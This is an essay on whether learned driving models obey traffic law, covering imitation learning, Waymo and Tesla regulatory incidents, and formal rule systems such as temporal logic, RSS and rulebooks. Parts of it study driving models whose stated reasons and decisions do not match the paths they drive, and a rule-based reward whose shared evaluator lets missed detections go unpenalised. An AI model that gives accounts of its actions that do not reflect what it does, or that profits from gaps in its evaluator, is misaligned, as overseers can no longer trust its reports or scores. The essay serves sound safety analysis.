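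Cespedes and colleagues note that they measured agreement with experienced drivers, not correctness. Agreement may be the best standard available for questions about hazard or clutter, but it is a poor one for right of way, because a rule can differ from what most drivers believe or do. If all twenty drivers thought that the larger vehicle goes first, a model that disagreed with them would be right. A test of priority in real traffic needs someone to apply the local traffic code to each clip, which is slower than collecting opinions but would give each question a definite correct answer.

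Some evidence suggests that training on rule questions also changes how a model would drive. Wei and colleagues had models predict a car's path in recorded drives. One model, InternVL-2.5-8B, was off by 4.15 metres when predicting three seconds ahead. After training on DriveQA, its error was 3.73 metres, and Ma and colleagues report 3.58 metres after training on DriveCombo. But the error is the distance from where the human driver actually went, so a smaller error means only that the model predicts drivers better, including where they break a rule.

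## Rule-following in vehicles trained on human driving

A network trained to predict the path a human driver would take can drive a car if the car steers along that path. Developers of driving models commonly start with this kind of imitation learning before adding other training.

### Learning to drive by copying

Each recording pairs what the car's cameras showed with the path the driver took over the next few seconds. The network receives the images and outputs a series of points for the car to pass through. Training lowers the average distance between these points and the ones on the human path:

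error = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t − h_t‖

Here p_t is the network's point at time t, h_t is the driver's, and T is the number of points. Engineers call the result a policy, a function that gives an action for each situation. On the road, the car repeatedly follows the start of the path, takes new pictures and calculates a new path.

Errors can build up when the network controls the car. If the car drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a position that careful drivers were seldom in, so the network has few examples to copy there. A test that only compares predicted paths with recordings does not detect this problem, because every prediction starts from where the human driver was.

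A network trained to copy human drivers can also learn to repeat the car's last action instead of responding to the road. Suppose the recordings contain ten images per second and a driver brakes for three seconds before a junction. Of the 30 images in which the driver brakes, 29 follow an image in which the driver was already braking. A network that receives the car's last action as an input can get those 29 right by repeating that action. It gets only the first one wrong, where the driver saw a reason to brake. When this network drives, it never brakes, because there is no earlier braking to repeat.

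Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine analysed this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, and would drive better with the light covered. To fix this, they let the learner act on different guesses about which inputs matter, and chose between the guesses by the results or by asking an expert.

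A network can also imitate how drivers wait for other vehicles without learning the rule they are following. A driver who has stopped for a school bus is nearly always still waiting a tenth of a second later, so a network can reproduce most of the wait by staying stopped once it has stopped. The driver should set off when the bus turns off its signals, but in recordings the surrounding cars usually set off at the same moment. The network could learn to go when the other cars go, which would be wrong whenever they go illegally.

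### Stated reasons and actual paths

Many newer driving models are vision-language-action models that write out a reason before they output a path. This could prevent shortcuts such as braking only because the car was already braking, since the model would need to state a valid reason, such as "the light is red". But it helps only if the stated reason affects the path.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined models that describe the scene, justify a move, name a decision such as "yield" or "keep lane", and then give a path. They first trained a model on human driving with written reasoning attached, then trained some versions further using rewards. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each part of the output was consistent with the parts before it. When four people checked 100 outputs, Gemini's judgments matched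 the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the question.

The table gives the percentage of consistent outputs on about 20,000 German road scenes. The training data came from the United States.

| Training | Decision fits reason | Path fits decision | Path fits reason | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human drivers | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Then rewards for paths close to the human one | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
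| Then rewards for close paths and for consistency | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

When the model was trained by imitation alone, its stated decision almost always fitted its stated reason, but its path fitted the reason less than half the time. Adding rewards for consistency closed part of this gap, and the resulting paths were only about 4% further from the human paths than those of the model in the second row.

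The researchers also edited hazards into 66 scenes. In one, they added a cyclist to the road. The model from the second row generated a reason to slow down, but its path sped up. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, generated a decision to yield but steered without slowing. The model trained for consistency braked. Across all 66 scenes, it produced both a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The difference is about two scenes, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of the models had trained on computer-generated images, which may explain some of the failures.

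Even perfect consistency would not show that the reason produced the path, since a network could work out each separately from the same image. A better test would be a causal intervention, such as overwriting the decision "keep lane" with "turn right" and seeing whether the car turns. Foutter and colleagues define faithful reasoning in terms of this kind of test, but they consider it impractical as a training target and use consistency instead.

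### One scene, two instructions

The instruction a model receives is easier to change than the reasons it writes. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models twice from the same starting point in a simulator, once with an instruction such as "turn left" and once with an alternative such as "go straight". Both instructions were safe and possible to follow. The researchers counted how often a model completed both, because a car that always turns left would complete the first without following any instruction.

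Each of the six main systems attempted 64 such pairs in three wordings, for a total of 192 paired attempts. LMDrive completed the most single instructions (12%) but no pairs. No system completed more than two of its 192 pairs (1.04%). Across all six systems, the other run in the pair failed for 93.2% of the successful runs.

The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because most of the missing pairs reflect how seldom the systems met the strict criteria at all. If LMDrive's success on one instruction had been independent of its success on the other, about 88% of its successes would still have lacked a counterpart.

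A test on recorded scenes is better evidence that the models neglected the instructions. In 441 pairs, the reference paths for the two instructions were on average 3.96 metres apart. The paths that four models predicted were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart, so changing the instruction hardly changed the predicted path.

A system can have this problem and still get good driving scores. In reconstructions of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it did not complete any pair. The systems also failed all 504 runs with multi-step instructions, which required visiting places in a set order, returning to an earlier place, or using a fallback if some condition held, which has much the same structure as a legal exception.

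These instructions were passengers' wishes, and a model that ignored them could still obey traffic law it had learned from recordings. However, a developer could not rely on a prompt to teach models like these a traffic rule.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

Cars on public roads provide evidence from real traffic, but with much less information about what happened inside the system. The best-documented case concerns Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

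In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and remain stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Recognising them is a perceptual task, but the driver must also keep waiting, even if other drivers go.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down its other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October.

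Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles and that public schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and announced a recall in December.

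In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

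The fact that most incidents came after the update is also weak evidence of whether the cars improved. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, most incidents could fall after the update even if their monthly rate had dropped by three quarters.

### Why the cars drove on

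A car that stops for a bus and then leaves too early has apparently detected the bus but failed to apply the duty to keep waiting. Waymo's explanation in its recall report for 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), partly supports this reading.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

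If this is right, the software applied a norm, but the wrong one. Drivers can have a duty both to wait for a school bus and not to obstruct it. The software seems to have treated the bus as a vehicle not to obstruct, and let that duty override the duty to wait. Waymo's update reversed that ranking for buses with their signals on.

This doesn't show that a neural network failed to learn the rule. Waymo's report describes what the features and the prediction method do but doesn't state which of them Waymo trained and which its engineers wrote. Companies commonly train networks to predict other road users' behavior, so the August change may well have involved a learned component. But a program written entirely by hand would make the same mistake if it contained "do not obstruct buses" without an exception for buses that are loading children.

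*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of a later incident that needs another explanation. On 12 January 2026, about two months after the update, a school bus stopped in Austin in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

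The Waymo car's software sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by a fifth car.

Here the software used the right condition for the rule but relied on a human agent to judge whether it was met. The agent wrongly answered "No", and driving on followed correctly from that answer. The immediate mistake was the agent's, but the software may have needed help because it had trouble recognising the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the school district met in December to review data on light patterns, which also suggests a perception problem.

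The remote answer may not fully explain what happened, because Waymo has said that its software stays in control of the car and does not rely solely on remote staff. Perhaps the software should have rejected an answer that the extended stop arms contradicted. Remote assistance also depends on a small staff. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

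The other cars may also have influenced the software, since four had passed by the time it moved. Education Week (2026) reports that other videos also show human drivers passing buses alongside automated cars. A policy trained on recordings could have learned to go when surrounding traffic goes, but nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that this happened. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

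A car may also slow and then drive on where no legal duty to wait applies. In another Waymo recall, NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Some of the school-bus incidents could therefore be part of a more general problem with deciding when it is safe to continue.

Mastering right of way includes knowing when to go, and Waymo's cars have also failed to do this. Lung and Carlson report that the cars froze and blocked other cars during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Drivers need a fallback rule for this situation, like the German provision that signs apply when the lights are off.

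Given the current evidence, a wrong ranking of duties explains the incidents before the update well, though this explanation relies on Waymo's own account. The best-documented incident after the update points to perception and a human error instead.

### Tesla and red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is more directly relevant to imitation because version 12 replaced hand-written code for driving on city streets with a single network trained on video clips, according to Tesla's 2024 release notes. In privately owned cars, the system only assists the driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over.

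In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), that covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2025) reports that NHTSA began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a Tesla approached a red light, continued into the junction and collided with other vehicles. The number of reports later rose to at least 80, with 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge*.

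In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla whether its system accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings and whether it responds to them appropriately (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The reports themselves can't show whether detection or response failed, because a car that misses a red light may enter the junction in exactly the same way as one that detects it but has learned the wrong response.

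The inquiry opened as a preliminary evaluation, and these documents contain allegations and questions rather than findings. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate Tesla inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. That inquiry concerns how the system handles glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

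NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, with three videos as evidence. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny it, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). Three videos can't establish how often the robotaxis speed or why, though one would expect a system that copies drivers who speed to do the same.

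Supervision makes Tesla's figures especially hard to interpret. If the driver brakes for a red light that the software would have run, no violation is counted. A driver may also wrongly blame the software. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but Digital Trends reports that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

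### Are human drivers any better?

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes in Austin before the district fitted cameras to all 519 buses in 2024. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Waymo's safety chief also cites more than 10,000 human violations a year and expresses confidence that Waymo's cars do better than people around school buses.

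That may be true, but these totals can't show it. Waymo's cars had committed about two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, roughly halfway through the school year. If human drivers committed about 5,000 in the same period, Waymo's share was about 0.5%. Its cars would then be better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.5% of all encounters with stopped school buses. Human violations have fallen since the cameras arrived, so the true threshold is higher.

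The number of encounters is a more useful denominator than mileage, because a car can break this rule only when it meets a stopped school bus. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the August software, all within about seven weeks, which works out at roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But that figure includes miles on motorways, where a car has no opportunity to break the rule. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters each week, and NHTSA asked for the number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

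The number of recorded violations also depends on how closely they are monitored. Austin's cameras record violations that might go unnoticed elsewhere, and the Los Angeles district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses. Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness, because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and the police to act on it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

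Crash rates measure safety rather than obedience to the law. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if this figure is right, a crash rate would leave out all the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall report, because none of them caused a collision.

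Investigators would need the car's internal records to find out whether a learned component was at fault. NHTSA has asked Waymo for a brief explanation of the decisions behind each violation, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. Engineers could also replay an incident in simulation, replacing only the August prediction method with the earlier one. If the car then stayed behind the stop arm, the new method would have contributed to the violation. Waymo's training records could show whether that method was learned.

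## The case for writing traffic rules into the system

If the right-before-left rule were written into a car's code, an engineer could read it, change it when the law changed, and cite it when a court asked why the car had gone first. A network trained on recordings has no such line of code, because whatever it has learned about priority is spread over a huge number of weights. Testers can check its behavior at only a sample of the crossings it might meet.

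More driving doesn't easily make up for this. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assume that the public will expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of test driving is 30 billion miles. A car that averaged one fatal accident per billion hours would still have a 37% chance of finishing that test without any, and the test would have to start again after each change to the car's planning software. A proof about written rules doesn't require test driving, although it does rely on assumptions.

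### What Prakken asks for

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, makes a more cautious case, based on Dutch law. He describes three ways to build a car that obeys the law. In the first, which he calls regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully and check this before it goes on the road. In the second, they enable the car to reason about the law while it drives. In the third, they train it on examples and test the result. Only the second puts legal rules inside the moving car, but Prakken concludes that all three need a formal version of the traffic code.

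Traffic rules interact. Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but drivers on unpaved roads must give way to those on paved ones, and everyone must give way to trams. Signs, traffic lights and officials' instructions override these rules, much as in Germany. A designer therefore can't match each of the car's actions to a single article of the traffic code. Someone has to work out how the rules combine, and Prakken thinks this is reliable only with a formal specification. It could also expose conflicts that the code leaves unresolved.

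He does not base his argument on changes in the law, because he considers Dutch traffic law fairly stable. Nor does he base it on the need to justify decisions. In his view, a car mainly has to behave lawfully, and its decisions need less explanation than those of programs that help lawyers. After an accident, a log of the car's internal actions may be enough. The ability to change a rule still matters when a car crosses a border, because it immediately needs different rules even if neither country has amended its code.

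### Right-before-left in temporal logic

The simple logical formula for section 8 of the German road code requires car A to yield to car B but doesn't specify how soon before or after B it may cross. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "always" and "at some later point". *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) uses it to write out German junction rules, drawing on the code, court decisions and advice from lawyers.

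Their version of right-before-left lists the combinations of turns that can bring two cars into conflict. For a car that turns left while the other drives straight on, it amounts to this, with shortened names:

G( LeftOf(e, o) ∧ ¬Light(e) ∧ TurnsLeft(e) ∧ Straight(o) ∧ SamePriority(e, o) → G(¬Endangers(e, o)) ∨ ¬InJunction(e) )

- e is the car that has to obey the rule, and o is another vehicle. The software checks the formula separately for each other vehicle.
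- G means "globally": whatever is in the brackets must hold now and at every later moment.
- LeftOf(e, o) is true if e approaches from the arm to the left of o's, so that o comes from e's right.
- ¬Light(e) means that no working traffic light controls e's approach. A light that is switched off doesn't count.
- TurnsLeft(e) and Straight(o) give the two cars' manoeuvres.
- SamePriority(e, o) is true if the signs rank neither car above the other. An approach with no sign has the value 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. Two drivers who both face give-way signs are equal, so right-before-left applies between them, as it should where a priority road bends.
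- → again means "if … then".
- G(¬Endangers(e, o)) requires that e does not endanger o from then on.
- ∨ ¬InJunction(e) offers the alternative that e is not in the junction.

If A comes from the south to turn left and B comes from the east, A can obey by waiting or by crossing without endangering B. A endangers B if it is in the area where their paths meet and B will be there within one second, or if A gets there within half a second of B. A also endangers B by making it brake, which means that B is no more than 15 metres behind A and is decelerating at 1 m/s² or more.

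The formula puts a number on the vague word "materially" in section 8. If B is 10 metres behind, slowing at 0.9 m/s² is acceptable and slowing at 1.1 m/s² is not. The researchers chose this number, which is not in the code, but a lawyer who thinks it is wrong can at least see what to object to.

The rule leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, police signals and blocked views. A car can also satisfy it by never entering the junction, so the rule does not resolve the four-car deadlock.

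Researchers can also use formal rules to measure how lawfully people drive. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) checked more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Only 62.9% kept a safe distance, 77.9% kept to the speed limit, and about 37% obeyed every rule. At two recorded junctions in the later study, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most of these never passed a stop sign, so compliance must have been lower among vehicles that did. Part of the shortfall may come from the researchers' thresholds, such as requiring a three-second standstill at the line. Even so, these recordings would be poor examples for a network meant to learn the law by imitation.

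### Turning a duty of care into metres

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye started from a vaguer norm, the tort-law duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case. The team's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives this duty one mathematical interpretation, built on five common-sense rules. One rule is that "right-of-way is given, not taken", which fits the German provision that a driver with priority must sometimes give it up.

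The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. For two cars in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_f² / (2·B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. In the worst case that the formula covers, the front car brakes at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b.

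As an illustration, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this, the rear car must respond within half a second and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula leaves a car that responds this way enough room to stop. So if all drivers kept to the assumptions, nobody would hit a car from behind. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that with several lanes, a situation counts as dangerous only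 if the cars are also too close sideways.

The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap in the example is five metres too short. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but the safe gap would grow to 65.4 metres and traffic would no longer flow normally. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, 22 metres would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, notes that the model's safety proofs assume that other vehicles follow the same principles, which human drivers may not do.

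A car could also break the law without coming dangerously close to anyone, for example by rolling through a stop sign at a deserted junction. Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any national law.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a driver can't obey every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled this with rulebooks, in which each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the highest excess speed. A car that has to speed can then speed as little as possible, whereas the formula for right-before-left treats every violation alike.

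The rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way round it crosses a double solid line. Swerving breaks the rule about the line but avoids a collision, which a higher-ranked rule forbids, so the car swerves. In the Waymo school-bus case, such a ranking would have let a reviewer see which of the two duties came first.

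A ranking of rules can be explicit and still be bad. In one of nuTonomy's experiments, a car faced two oncoming vehicles, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and could not avoid hitting one. When all collisions ranked equally in the rulebook, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path let it brake to a lower speed. When avoiding fault ranked first, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Many people would choose the milder crash. Censi and colleagues say that governments, not engineers, should settle priorities about safety and liability after public discussion.

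The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as rules are added. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups decides which rule takes priority in most of these pairs, including many that nobody has considered.

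Rulebooks can include learned rules. Developers write the top-ranked safety rules by hand, but they can let the car learn lower-ranked ones, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle, from local driving.

### Training a network against written rules

Written rules can also shape a network during training and then drop out. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, turned parts of the UK Highway Code into logic and used the result as a reward. Their method has five steps:

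1. A small vision-language-action model learns to copy the throttle and steering of an expert driver in the CARLA simulator. The expert is itself a program that follows rules.
2. For each camera image, a second, fixed vision-language model fills in a list of true-or-false statements, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross.
3. A logic program works out from this list which of three checks apply. They cover speed for the conditions, following distance, and slowing down for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority.
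4. The driving model proposes four actions. For each one, a simple formula for the car's motion predicts where it will be a moment later, and the checks score the result.
5. Training makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

An action scores +1 for each applicable check it passes and −1 for each it fails. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 0.05 times the share of checks passed, minus the squared difference from the expert's action. Suppose all three checks apply because a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing. Before the deduction, an action that slows the car passes all three and gets 1.05, while one that keeps its speed and fails only the pedestrian check gets (1 + 1 − 1)/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ 0.37. The checks therefore reward slowing down even if the expert did not.

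The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% for the best of three training methods. The separate scores for each check are more informative and range from −1 (the model failed every time the check applied) to 1 (it always passed).

| Check | After imitation | After training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for the conditions | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
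| Priority of pedestrians and cyclists | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that scored 92.9% had failed the pedestrian check every time. It could still score that high because the check seldom decided the overall result, as with the benefit networks that scored 99% without the age condition. Following distance hardly improved. Dagda and colleagues suggest it is harder because it depends on what other vehicles do.

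The result is promising, but the researchers tested the model on about 3,600 recorded simulator images and never had it drive, so its mistakes could not build up as they would on a road. They also chose the speed thresholds and distance multipliers themselves. To pass the pedestrian check, the car only has to begin slowing down, even if it does not go on to give way.

All three checks favour slower driving, and nothing in the reward directly encourages progress. When driving straight, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated less. It may have learned general caution as well as the rules.

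A bigger problem is that the same evaluator supplied both the reward and the compliance score. If the second model fails to detect a pedestrian, the check does not apply, and the network is not penalised for driving on, either in training or in the test. The evaluator may also have detected conditions that weren't present. The researchers collected their data in clear and rainy weather, yet their results include icy roads, on which compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%. If the ice was a labelling error, the network learned to slow down for ice that wasn't there, and this counted as lawful driving. CARLA records the true positions of pedestrians, so an independent score is possible.

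It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rules. The average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% during the second stage, so the network was still getting better at imitation. Dagda and colleagues did not train a version on the imitation penalty alone, but they did leave out one rule at a time. Violations of the pedestrian rule rose from 0% to 6.1% when that rule was left out, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. The pedestrian rule may therefore have contributed less to the improvement than it appears from the table.

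### What written rules cannot supply

Every formula here needs facts about the scene, which in a modern car usually come from a neural network. Prakken considers interpreting sensor data a major obstacle. For example, Dutch law forbids drivers to cut across a motorised funeral procession, so a car must be able to recognise one. In 2014, Google's cars detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels and could not have picked out a police officer waving at traffic to stop. Recognition has improved enormously since then, but even a perfect rule gives the wrong answer when the car misreads the scene.

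A different problem is that words such as "reasonable" and "safe" are vague. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. One project, described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving and wrote each in two versions because of vague terms. One version detects clear compliance and the other detects clear violations. For hindering another driver, the first might count a manoeuvre as compliant only if the other car does not slow at all, and the second might count it as a violation only if the other car brakes hard. This reflects the vagueness of the rules better than a single threshold would, but it leaves the system unable to classify the cases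 in between.

Prakken replies that a car does not need the full meaning of a vague term, only a policy that stays within that meaning. This works up to a point, but a car that keeps a wide margin under one rule can break another. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on certain 35 mph roads for safety, and police in California stopped one that was holding up a queue at 24 mph. Neural networks have the same difficulty, because a car driven by one also has some limit on how much it will hinder others before it waits, but nobody chose that limit or can look it up.

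Exceptions to traffic rules are a problem mainly when nobody foresees them, since known ones can be written in with enough work. Dutch drivers must keep right, except in a motorway traffic jam, and an official can override both the duty and the exception. If exceptions are written explicitly, each rule must list everything that can defeat it, so adding one exception may mean changing many rules. Prakken notes that software can generate these lists automatically. Language models may also help translate the rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a system that uses one to turn traffic rules into temporal logic. But Prakken doubts that logical methods can recognise when a case calls for a new exception unless someone has programmed that in. He is no more hopeful about learning from Dutch court decisions, which are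 too few and too inconsistent.

Finally, a good driver sometimes departs from the letter of a rule. In the Netherlands, someone who drives safely through a red light to get an injured person to hospital may be acting lawfully, because a general principle permits offences that are necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Other departures are illegal but accepted, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit in a line of cars all doing the same. Prakken therefore calls such driving "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed". A rulebook can allow for this by ranking another goal above the speed limit, but then the company has to put in writing that its cars may speed, whereas a network can learn to speed without anyone having approved it.

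### Producing, verifying and justifying lawful driving

The claim that a car needs written rules could mean that the car needs them to drive lawfully, that other people need them to check its driving, or that someone needs them to defend what it did.

It is unproven that traffic rules must be written into a system for it to drive lawfully. Human drivers don't calculate with formulas, and a small vision-language model learned to answer most of DriveQA's priority questions from examples. Answering questions is far from driving lawfully on real roads, but the problems with imitation show only that recordings of human driving are not enough. Developers can also correct the recordings, add text, or reward compliance. Dagda and colleagues rewarded compliance, and their finished model drives without the logic program. These methods all use the written law during development but don't require it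 in the running car.

The case is much stronger for verification. Checking whether a car is lawful requires a standard other than its own behaviour or the average driver's, and most drivers broke at least one rule on the motorways Maierhofer and colleagues studied. An examiner can apply the ordinary text of the traffic code to a few hours of driving, but checking millions of miles requires software, and the software needs formal rules. People can use these rules to monitor any kind of car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately defined RSS without reference to how a car works inside. The monitor needs its own source of facts, or it will repeat the car's errors.

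Justifying a car's action can mean showing that it was lawful or explaining why the car took it. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a machine-readable code that would show whether and why a car broke a rule. With a record of positions and speeds, such a code could assess whether a car run entirely by a neural network drove lawfully, but it could not reveal what caused the network's decision. The network's own statement that it yielded under section 8 could not reveal the cause either, since the driving models that Foutter and colleagues tested often produced reasons that did not fit their path. A rule in the control software can explain the car's movement, as long as the rule determined it. Courts may seldom need that explanation. According to Prakken, liability for traffic offences in Dutch law depends largely on whether the driver broke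 a traffic rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed, and hardly ever on what the driver was thinking.
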